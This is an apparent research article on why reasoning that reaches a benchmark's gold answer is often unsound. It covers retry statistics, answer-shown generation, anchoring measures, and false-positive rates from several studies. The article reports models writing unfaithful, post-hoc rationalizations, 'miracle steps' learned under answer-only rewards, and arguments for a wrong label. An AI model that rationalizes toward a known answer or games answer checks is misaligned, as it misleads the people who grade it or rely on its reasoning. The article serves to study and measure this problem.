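Retrying does not make an individual rationale worse, but a late success suggests that something is wrong. The builder does not know *s* in advance, and each failed attempt makes it more likely that the question is one of the hard ones. The table below sorts the same 100 questions by the attempt on which they first pass.

| First pass on attempt | Easy questions | Hard questions | Unsound share |
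|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 78% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the easy questions have passed, so the unsound share is already close to 83%, the share for hard questions.

A builder could use figures like these to decide when to stop sampling. Stroebl and colleagues count a correct solution as a benefit of 1 and subtract a fixed penalty for each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even with no penalty for computation. In the 100-question example, if an unsound reference does as much harm as a sound one does good, a reference is worth storing only when it is more likely sound than not, so the builder should stop after two attempts. If an unsound reference does four times as much harm, only references from the first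 attempt are worth storing.

#### The general result

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version. They propose PACE, a method for training a model on its own solutions that draws only two attempts per question and has the model repair its failures instead of sampling further. To justify drawing so few attempts, they analyze a question on which exactly one of *n* attempts passes.

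They assume that *g* is the same for every question, that the filter accepts every correct solution, and that all values of *s* between 0 and 1 are equally likely before sampling. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected chance that the accepted solution is a false positive rises strictly with *n*, because more failures make lower values of *s* more likely, and a lower *s* always means a higher unsound share among accepted rationales.

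The expected unsound share in their model is *gn*/(1 + *gn*). With *g* = 0.25, it is 33% for one pass in two attempts, 50% for one in four and 80% for one in 16. With *g* = 0.01, it is 14% for one in 16. The share approaches 100% as *n* grows, but levels off at 83% in the 100-question example, because Rao and colleagues allow for questions that the generator can hardly ever solve soundly and the example has none with *s* below 0.05. They also give a simpler argument, based on a single best estimate of *s*, in which every accepted solution is a false positive once *n* reaches 1/*g*, or four attempts on a four-option question. This clearly overstates the problem, since guessing would produce one match in four attempts on average, but such a result does not rule out a sound rationale.

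#### The test with human graders

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, wrote up to eight responses to each problem, and software compared their final answers with the gold answer. The researchers grouped problems by how many responses it took to get both a pass and a failure. In the first group, one of the first two responses passed and the other failed. In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

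Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group a response came from. Each response had one grader. Two judge models graded 1,000 accepted responses from each group. The table shows the share they marked as false positives.

| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
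| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be chance. The same trend appeared in the judge models' grades of much larger samples, so it seems well established. The rates themselves are less certain, since the human graders found about two to four times as many false positives as the judge models did. The first group also leaves out any problem on which both of the first two responses passed, so 28% is not the rate for the easiest problems.

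The judge models were told to fail a response if it contained a material mathematical error, a contradiction or an unjustified jump, or if they were not convinced that the solution was fully reliable. They were also told to fail it if the final answer was wrong, incomplete or did not answer the question. Rao and colleagues do not give separate criteria for the human graders. Some of the false positives may therefore be bad answers that the matching software accepted, rather than right answers with bad reasoning.

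In one example published by Rao and colleagues, the problem asks for the whole-number part *a* of √2 and for 1/*b*, where *b* is the decimal part, but the gold answer lists only the value of 1/*b*, which is √2 + 1. A response could leave out *a* and still match. One response from a Llama model calculates 1/*b* as roughly 2.42, produces strings of unrelated words, and then gives 2.414 as its final answer, which is closer to the true value than anything it had derived. Rao and colleagues classify this as a lucky guess.

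#### When rare successes are sound

When a model rarely solves a problem, the reasoning behind its correct answers can still be valid. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, reports a manual check of 105 rationales from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the gold answer to a GSM8K problem. The graders found 96 of them valid. On problems with a pass rate of 10% or less, 11 of the 15 rationales were valid, one was invalid, and the other three were for a problem with a wrong gold answer.

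This fits the formula if *g* is very small, which is likely for GSM8K because its answers are numbers. If the pass rate is 5% and one accepted rationale in 12 is unsound, *g* must be below half a percent. But those 12 rationales came from only four problems, so the evidence for hard problems is limited. Rao and colleagues' much higher rates probably have several causes, including harder and more varied problems, stricter grading, and some incomplete gold answers. A builder would need to check a sample before applying either set of figures to a new benchmark.

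### Retrying toward a wrong gold answer

If the gold answer is wrong, only unsound rationales can pass the filter, so retrying does only harm.

To test how often sampled reasoning reaches a wrong gold answer, Rao and colleagues replaced the gold answer with "0" on 20% of their training questions. Llama 3.1 8B matched 4.3% of these corrupted answers with two attempts per question and 28.1% with 16. Zero is unusually easy to reach by accident, so most wrong gold answers would probably be matched less often, but the increase is still a reason for caution when sampling many times per question.

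A builder using a weak generator can also miss a wrong gold answer that a stronger generator would reveal by failing repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the gold answer at least once on every GSM8K problem except one, where it failed in all 10,000 attempts. The gold answer to that problem was wrong, but the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched it at least three times. The larger model's failures would have given a builder a strong reason to inspect the question. With only the smaller model, the builder could have stored a rationale for a false answer without noticing.

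*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) reproduces a less obvious case, also from GSM8K. In the problem, Gerald used to run the 400-meter hurdles in 40 seconds, and a new diet improves his speed by 10%. The gold answer is 36 seconds, which takes 10% off the time. But running 10% faster means dividing the time by 1.1, which gives about 36.4 seconds. The filter would reject the correct method and keep the incorrect one, however many solutions the generator produced.

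### Estimating whether the generator can solve a question

For multiple-choice questions, a builder can use the number of matches to judge whether the generator does better than guessing. Schumann and Riezler call a question solvable for a model if the model's true pass rate is above 1/*m*, the rate for random guessing among *m* options. The true pass rate is unknown, so they estimate the probability that it is above 1/*m*.

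They start by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *c* matches in *n* attempts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *c* and 1 + *n* − *c*. This is a curve that peaks at the observed pass rate, *c*/*n*, and becomes narrower as attempts accumulate. The probability that the question is solvable is the area under the curve above the guessing rate:

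P(solvable) = ∫ Beta(*μ*; 1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*) d*μ*, taken from *μ* = 1/*m* to *μ* = 1.

Suppose that a generator makes eight attempts at a four-option question. The formula gives a 30% probability that the question is solvable if one attempt matches, 60% if two match and 95% if four match. A single match is weaker evidence the more attempts it took. The probability is 84% if it took two attempts, 63% if it took four, and only 5% if it took 16. With ten options, guessing succeeds less often, so a single match in 16 attempts still gives 48%.

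Schumann and Riezler compared the formula with rationales from two open-weight models, Llama 3 1B and Llama 3 8B, on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. Each model wrote 32 rationales per question, and GPT-4.1 judged whether they were sound. Among questions with the same number of matches, the share with at least one sound rationale was close to the calculated probability.

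The formula does not give the chance that a particular accepted rationale is sound. If the answers from unsound attempts are spread evenly across the options, then *g* equals 1/*m*, and the pass rate is above the guessing rate whenever *s* is above zero. The hard question in the earlier example therefore counts as solvable, although 83% of its accepted rationales are unsound. A builder can estimate the unsound share by rewriting the formula from the start of this section in terms of the pass rate *p*, which gives *g*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *g*)*p*). For a four-option question, a pass rate of 70% implies that about 14% of accepted rationales are unsound, and a pass rate of 40% implies that half are.

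Both calculations assume even guessing, an assumption that is often wrong. A tempting wrong option can keep the pass rate below chance even when the few matching rationales are sound. If some options are clearly implausible, a model can beat 1/*m* by elimination without solving the problem. The estimates are therefore better for deciding which references to inspect first than which to trust.

### Choosing among several accepted rationales

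Extra attempts can improve the reference for a single question if the builder has a good way of ranking the accepted rationales, but not if the builder picks one at random. Iyengar shows that as attempts increase, the success rate of a system that always takes the highest-scoring candidate approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. Whether this beats picking a random accepted candidate depends on how well the scores separate good solutions from bad ones.

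Schumann and Riezler compared several methods of choosing among accepted rationales. From each of three datasets in multiple-choice form, they took 200 questions with 6 to 32 accepted rationales each. They picked one rationale per question with each method and had GPT-4.1 judge whether it was sound. The table gives the percentage judged sound. The row for a perfect choice gives the percentage of questions that had at least one sound rationale.

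| How the rationale was chosen | 1B, AQuA | 1B, MATH | 1B, GSM8K | 8B, AQuA | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.0 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 63.3 | 90.2 |
| Longest | 26.0 | 27.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Shortest | 47.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Scoring model | 67.3 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 95.7 |
| Scoring model adjusted for solvability | 70.0 | 65.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 83.5 | 96.2 |
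| Perfect choice | 79.5 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |

The random row shows what an ordinary answer filter would keep. More than half of the smaller model's accepted rationales on AQuA and MATH were unsound, compared with 18.5% and 36.7% for the larger model. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the comparison leaves out questions with fewer than six accepted rationales, where a matching answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning.

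The judge seems reliable enough for these purposes. On 200 GSM8K rationales that people had graded, its grades matched theirs 97% of the time, and it was stricter in all six disagreements. It also marked 41 of 200 human-written AQuA solutions as flawed, and Schumann and Riezler found an error in every one of the 41 when they read them. The larger model's accepted rationales on AQuA were therefore about as good as the human-written ones.

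Choosing the longest rationale did much worse than choosing at random in every column. The scoring models did best, although their training used no human judgments of reasoning. The ordinary version learned to predict whether a rationale's answer matched the gold answer. The adjusted version gave less credit to matches on questions that the generator probably could not solve, which added between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points. But no ranking method can find a sound rationale that the generator never wrote, and for about a fifth of the AQuA and MATH questions, all of the smaller model's accepted rationales were unsound.

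## What changes when the generator is shown the answer

When the generator is shown the gold answer, the answer filter removes very few unsound rationales. The model can end any text with that answer, so *g*, the chance that an unsound attempt passes, is close to 1, and a match is very weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose such a generator writes sound rationales 60% of the time and ends 98% of its unsound ones with the gold answer. The filter then raises the sound share from 60% to only 60.5%.

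Any soundness has to come from the generator itself, and showing it the answer may well help. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, had a language model write rationales for Chinese classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Two annotators rated samples of the text from 1 to 5. Adding the correct label to the prompt clearly improved the ratings. Without it, the model gave short explanations that looked at the question from one angle, and sometimes argued for the wrong answer. (Part of the gain is built into the ratings, since one of the criteria was whether the rationale justified the label.)

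The same model also generated a justification for a wrong label. Shi and colleagues gave it the questions "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" and labeled the pair as unmatched. The model wrote that both questions have the same intent, then suggested that some broader context might call for more precise wording, and concluded that the two did not match. If the wrong label were the gold answer, this text would pass the filter.

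When the prompt includes the answer, a rationale that fails to reach that answer is more informative than one that matches it. Shi and colleagues found some rationales that contradicted the label in the prompt, and discarded them because they thought a mismatch probably meant the reasoning was faulty. It could equally mean the label is wrong, so these questions seem worth rechecking before discarding the rationales.

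### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a visible answer shapes the reasoning a model writes. Their model receives a question *Q* and an answer *A*, and writes reasoning *R* that connects them. They were worried that a student model trained on this reasoning learns from P(*R* | *Q*, *A*) but must later reason without the answer, from P(*R* | *Q*). They call the dependence on the answer "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

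**Lexical anchoring** measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reasoning:

Σ idf(*w*) · min(n(*w*, *R*), n(*w*, *A*)) / Σ idf(*w*) · n(*w*, *A*)

Both sums run over the content words *w* that are in the answer but not in the question. The terms n(*w*, *R*) and n(*w*, *A*) are the number of times *w* occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(*w*) gives rare words more weight. A score of 0.3 means that 30% of the answer's distinctive wording, by weight, appears in the reasoning.

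**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much easier the answer makes it to predict the reasoning, token by token (a token is a word or part of one):

average over *t* of [H(next token | *Q*, *R* up to *t*) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* up to *t*)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model gives one next token all the probability and large when it spreads the probability over many. A scoring model predicts each measured token in the finished text twice, once without the answer and once with it. If the answer makes no difference, the score is zero. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured this at only five points in each text, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

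**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer:

[ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − ℓ(*A* | *Q*)] / −ℓ(*A* | *Q*), limited to the range 0 to 1

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The denominator is the answer's surprisal when the model is given only the question, and the score is the fraction of that surprisal that the reasoning removes.

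None of these measures shows whether the reasoning is sound. A good proof should make its conclusion predictable, so an excellent reference could score high on the third measure. Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 makes 1/4 easy to predict, but so does cancelling the sixes, which is an invalid step. A high trajectory score is more suspicious because it means the answer influenced wording that the question had left open, but the text can still be correct.

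### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the generator not to reveal what it knows. Peng and colleagues tested this on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Their answers were full chat responses from Qwen3-Max, much longer than a typical gold answer. A neutral prompt asked for a solution and an explanation of how to reach it. A suppression prompt repeated three times that the explanation must not "explicitly output or hint at any information" from the solution. A stronger version also forbade any sign of having seen the solution, and warned that a model that revealed it would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

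The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more dependence on the answer. On the trajectory and probabilistic measures, 0 is the average for text that the model wrote without seeing the answer.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
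| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Suppression lowered word overlap by 3–4% but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, in which people trying not to think of a white bear have to keep it in mind to check that they are avoiding it. They hypothesize that a model that must avoid the answer may likewise consult it at every step to decide what to leave out, and they leave tests of the model's internal workings to future work.

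The increase is less certain than the table suggests. When Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second model, Qwen3-8B, the stronger prompt raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.6%. Two other baselines, apparently also forms of suppression, scored slightly below the neutral prompt on this measure, although their text revealed more about the answer. An earlier version of the study used a different measure instead of trajectory anchoring, and the increase in that measure mostly disappeared after recalibration against blind text. Peng and colleagues were right to drop that measure, because it described the shape of the text and was sensitive to length. Overall, there is good evidence that suppression doesn't make the text much less dependent on the answer, but weaker evidence that it makes the text more dependent on it.

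### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose a different method, in which the model is still shown the answer but first writes a numbered outline. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description of the operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the question, the answer and this outline. Guo and colleagues use chemistry templates in a similar way, but they fixed the steps before the generator was shown any answer.

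The skeleton lowered all three scores by between 22% and 30%, but the text was still far from blind reasoning. Trajectory anchoring, for example, was 2.3 for blind text, 31.5 with the neutral prompt and 22.8 with a skeleton, so the skeleton removed less than a third of the excess over blind text. When Peng and colleagues swapped the visible answer for another one and had the model write again, the content words changed almost as much with a skeleton (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) as with the neutral prompt (0.90), though some of that change would have happened on any second attempt.

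They also prove a limit on how much information about the answer the skeleton can carry. Each step's tag is one of eight, so *n* steps convey at most 3*n* bits, plus whatever leaks through the descriptions and the number of steps. This is a tight limit for a long chat response, but the answer to a four-option question is only 2 bits, so a single tag could give it away. The proof also doesn't cover the second phase, in which the model sees the answer again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report a version that withholds the answer from that phase. Such a version might be more useful to a benchmark builder, because a matching final answer would again count as some evidence, provided the skeleton had not leaked it.

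#### Results from training

Peng and colleagues then trained several models on each kind of text. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended questions, on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. For the last row, a generator specially trained in the skeleton format wrote the text.

| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
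|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, trained generator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The skeleton text was the best of the answer-shown versions, but all of them lowered AIME scores sharply. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of comparable mathematics in the training data, so showing the answer may not be the only cause. A smaller experiment included blind reasoning, which a strong model wrote without seeing the answer. On ArenaHard, training on one blind attempt per question gave 45.2, and training on the best of three gave 46.7. Answer-shown text from the neutral prompt gave 44.0, and skeleton text gave 48.2, or 55.1 with the trained generator. Showing the answer therefore improved on blind generation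 only when the skeleton was added.

The evidence most relevant to benchmark references comes from two judge models, which read the question and the reasoning and scored how well the reasoning could stand on its own. GPT-5.4 gave the neutral text 3.58 out of 5, the suppressed text 3.69 and the skeleton text 4.11. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked them in the same order, with smaller gaps. These results are encouraging, but Peng and colleagues built and tested the method for training data, on questions with long, open-ended answers. It is not yet clear whether a skeleton would make the reference for a multiple-choice question more likely to be sound.

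### Making the text sound unaided

Other builders have tried to make text generated with the answer shown read as if the generator had not seen it. *Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its references as a standard for another model's reasoning, much as a benchmark would, but for training. One model wrote a caption for each audio recording. DeepSeek V3.1, a text model, then received the caption, the question, the options and the gold answer, but not the recording.

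The prompt required the model to explain in 200 to 600 words why that answer was correct. The explanation had to identify the key audio evidence, rule out the other options and sound like "analysis, not pre-knowledge". If the caption was unrelated to the question and answer, the model was to write only "None". He et al. used this pipeline for about 69,000 training questions. During training, a judge model scored the student's reasoning by its similarity to the reference, which the judge's prompt labeled "Ground Truth".

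He and colleagues publish one example in full. The question asks which environmental sound is audible beneath a conversation, and the gold answer is footsteps crunching steadily. The caption describes a large station hall with a murmuring crowd, a mechanical hum and a rhythmic metallic clatter, probably from a train. It doesn't mention footsteps, which the reference reasoning acknowledges at the start. The reasoning then eliminates the other three options and chooses footsteps because people walk around in busy stations. It rules out doors opening repeatedly by citing a single "sharp metallic click", which is not in the published caption. It rules out passing traffic because the recording is indoors, although the caption arguably supports traffic better than footsteps, since it describes what is probably a moving train.

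The gold answer may still be right, since the captioning model could have missed the footsteps. In that case, a student that detected the footsteps and cited them would be reasoning better than the reference, but the judge could mark it down for reasoning differently.

The first stage of training nevertheless raised accuracy on MMAR, an audio benchmark, from 70.1% to 73.1%. A separate score for reasoning quality reached 64.3%, compared with 57.4% when He and colleagues used rewards from an earlier method without reference reasoning. These results suggest that the references helped on average, but give little indication of how many contain faults like those in the station example.

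#### Rewriting phrases that betray the label

Shi and colleagues cleaned their rationales after generation so that a model trained on them would not learn to write as if it already knew the label. They searched for phrases such as "aligns with the given label", and human annotators then deleted the sentence or rewrote the logic. About 50 in every 10,000 rationales needed these edits.

That figure is reassuring only about the phrases that Shi and colleagues list. The argument that the two lily questions differ contains none of them, so a search for those phrases would miss it. Rewriting the logic is more useful than deleting the sentence, because an annotator who has to rebuild an argument may notice that it doesn't work. But annotators can do this only for rationales that the search finds.

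### What cleaning removes

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, measured how this kind of cleaning affects a student model. An 8-billion-parameter teacher read 18,388 patient histories with their correct diagnoses and wrote reasoning for each. It often wrote that "the ground truth is" a certain disease. Singh, Pathak and Singh trained one small student on the raw text and another on the text after a pattern-matching rule had deleted these statements. They then tested both students on 2,000 other cases without giving them the diagnoses.

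The student trained on raw text wrote a "ground truth" statement in 33.9% of the test cases, and 89.1% of those statements named the wrong disease. It repeated the wrong disease as its final diagnosis about three-quarters of the time. The student trained on cleaned text used the phrase in only three cases. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the raw-text student and 15.5% for the teacher when it wasn't shown the diagnosis.

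Cleaning therefore helped training. The gain over the raw-text student is small, though, and Singh and colleagues trained each student only once, so some of it could be luck. The 33.9% is a lower bound, since their rule detects only one family of phrases.

Cleaning doesn't change the teacher's arguments. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an 18-year-old has mild facial weakness, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised level of a muscle enzyme. The teacher wrote that these are classic signs of nemaline myopathy, a rare muscle disease, and then that it thought this was the ground truth. The rule deleted only the second statement, so any rationalization in the first remained.

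Cleaning also made the student sound more confident. The student trained on cleaned text corrected itself 0.15 times per response, compared with 0.83 for the student trained on raw text, and expressed uncertainty less than half as often, although about 80% of its diagnoses were still wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest that the "ground truth" statements led the raw-text student to argue with itself.

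Cleaning helps a benchmark reference much less, because the reference is mainly used for comparison and no student needs to learn its phrasing. Deleting "the ground truth is" mostly removes a reason for reviewers to read the argument more carefully. Builders who clean their references should probably keep the original text as well.

### When working backwards is fine

Mathematicians often find a proof by working backwards from the result. Whether the proof is valid depends on its steps, which a reader can check without knowing how the mathematician found them. On this view, it doesn't matter that a generator saw the gold answer, as in STaR's hint step.

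This seems right wherever someone can check the whole derivation, as in arithmetic, algebra, formal proofs, and the steps of the chemistry benchmark that software can verify. Checking also gives some protection against wrong gold answers, because a valid argument from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. A rationale for a wrong answer must therefore contain a bad step that a checker can find.

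However, the defence depends entirely on the check. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that models solving hard mathematics problems sometimes make a clearly illogical jump to the correct answer and present it as proven. The same models classify the step as illogical when asked about it separately. They made these jumps without the answer in the prompt, and a generator that is shown the answer already has the conclusion it needs to jump to.

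A derivation can also be valid and still make a poor reference. Suppose a question asks for the positive solution of *x*² + 3*x* = 70, and the gold answer is 7. A generator that has been shown the answer can write that 49 + 21 = 70, so *x* = 7. This confirms the answer but doesn't show how to find it. A model that factors the equation into (*x* − 7)(*x* + 10) = 0 does more work, and its solution shares almost no steps with the reference.

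#### Where it fails

Diagnostic evidence rarely proves the answer, so it has to favor the answer over other diagnoses, which a generator explaining one disease can easily leave out. Suppose a set of symptoms appears in 90% of patients with disease A and in 90% of patients with disease B, which is ten times as common. A rationale for A can truthfully say that the symptoms are typical of A, but a patient with those symptoms is still ten times as likely to have B. Checking each statement would find no error, because the fault is an omission. The printed part of the nemaline myopathy rationale similarly lists what fits the disease without saying why the patient does not have another muscle disease.

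Asking the generator to rule out the alternatives is sensible but may not be enough. The prompt from He and colleagues asked for this, but the model already knew which option to keep and dismissed the others on thin evidence. It is useful to ask whether the generator could argue equally well for a rival answer. It could not do this for 16/64 = 1/3 without making a false step. For the lily questions, it did argue for the wrong label, but noticeably less well.

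The same problem arises with questions of interpretation, such as what a speaker feels or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Some evidence usually points each way, and a generator that knows the answer can choose which evidence to mention. Many questions about images in MMRB and CRYSTAL are probably only partly a matter of interpretation. A reviewer can confirm that an object is in the picture, but must still judge whether it settles the question.

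Forecasting is perhaps the worst case, because good reasoning often leads to an answer that turns out to be wrong. If the evidence on Monday gives a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday, a sound forecaster who has to pick one outcome will say that it will stay dry. If it then rains, the gold answer is "rain" and the filter rejects the sound forecast. A generator that is shown the outcome will collect the signs of rain and play down the other evidence, and the resulting reference would lead a grader to reward hindsight.

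### Rationalizing without seeing the answer

Withholding the gold answer does not fully prevent rationalization, because a model can lean toward an answer before it starts to reason. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for this with 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions. Each pair compares the same two things in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, so one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

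They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the same reasoning would have led it to answer yes. Instead, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times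 to the second.

The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for models that reason at length before answering: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. All of these models are now old, but newer ones don't necessarily have lower rates, since Arcuschin and colleagues found that some stronger models had higher rates than their predecessors.

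The lean may not cause the reasoning. Reordering a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the different facts could produce different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is the better explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

When a builder generates rationales without showing the model the gold answer, a bias like this makes *g* depend on that answer. If a model tends to answer "no", its unsound rationales will usually pass when the gold answer is "no" and usually fail when it is "yes". The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but they count only pairs on which a model did much worse on one question than on the other. If a model reaches the right answer early and then generates an argument to justify it, these figures would not include the case, and the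 rationale would pass the filter.

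## How often accepted reasoning is unsound

Several research groups have measured how often the reasoning is unsound. They generate solutions and have people or a judge model read them, usually checking only those with the right answer. The share found to have unsound reasoning ranges from about 8% to 81%. Most of this variation seems to come from the task and the strength of the generator, though the choice of judge also matters.

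### Yes/no questions

The highest rate comes from an experiment with a weak model and two possible answers. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested the open-weight model Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. Given six worked examples, the model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. GPT-4 then judged whether each rationale was factually correct and logically consistent. Its prompt included the supporting facts that StrategyQA stores with each question, so it did not have to rely on memory.

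Fifty-nine percent of the solutions had the right answer, but GPT-4 judged only 19% of those to have valid reasoning. Filtering these solutions by answer correctness would have kept about four unsound rationales for every sound one.

Guessing accounts for nearly all of this. Assuming every sound rationale reached the right answer, 11% of all solutions were sound and right, 48% were unsound but right, and 41% were wrong. The unsound solutions therefore reached the right answer 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. In the earlier notation, *s* was 0.11 and *g* was 0.54.

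Kawabata and Sugawara judged 100 of the rationales themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 19% could therefore be wrong, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Even if every disagreement was a sound rationale that GPT-4 had wrongly rejected, only about a third of the rationales would be sound.

Llama-2 7B is now outdated, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It still shows how often accepted reasoning can be unsound when a benchmark's yes/no questions are too hard for the generator.

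### Competition mathematics

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many right answers with faulty reasoning in mathematics, where guessing should be much harder. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and those in OlympiadBench, another competition set, include formulas and intervals. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding only correct final answers. Four annotators, with some automated help, then sorted the faults in its solutions that had correct answers into six types.

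| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, when *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused or invalid steps, followed by the correct expression with no derivation | 21 |
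| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Their example of a numerical coincidence is cancelling the sixes in 16/64. Another comes from a common competition format that asks for *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is a probability. The correct probability was 7/22 and a faulty solution gave 9/20, but the numerator and denominator add up to 29 in both. A format that makes answers easy to check can therefore also make *g* larger. In one miracle step, the model set up a wrong equation whose solution was −827, then wrote the correct answer, 73, on the next line.

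A miracle step harms a reference more than a missing check that *x* is not zero, because it leaves a gap where the hardest part of the solution should be. An editor can add the missing check in a few words, and even without it a grader can compare the other steps fairly. A judge who fails a rationale for either fault will report a much higher unsound rate than one who fails it only for a miracle step.

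#### Where miracle steps come from

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach the answers without reasoning by having it give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely responses. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other false positives.

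Mang and colleagues think memorization during training is a likely contributor, although they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Even 64 random guesses among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include the right one only about 6% of the time. If Mang and colleagues are right, a model may have memorized the gold answer to a published problem, so leaving that answer out of the prompt does not guarantee blind generation.

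#### Rates for weak and strong models

The same researchers measured how many problems the trained model could solve with sound reasoning when given many attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, after its judgments were found to agree well with expert annotations (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model found a sound solution to 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. The share it answered correctly at least once was 31.2 percentage points higher. For more than half of the problems it answered correctly at least once, the judge found no sound solution in any of the 1,024 attempts, so selecting by answer correctness would have kept only reasoning that the judge considered unsound.

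Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems. False positives made up 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%).

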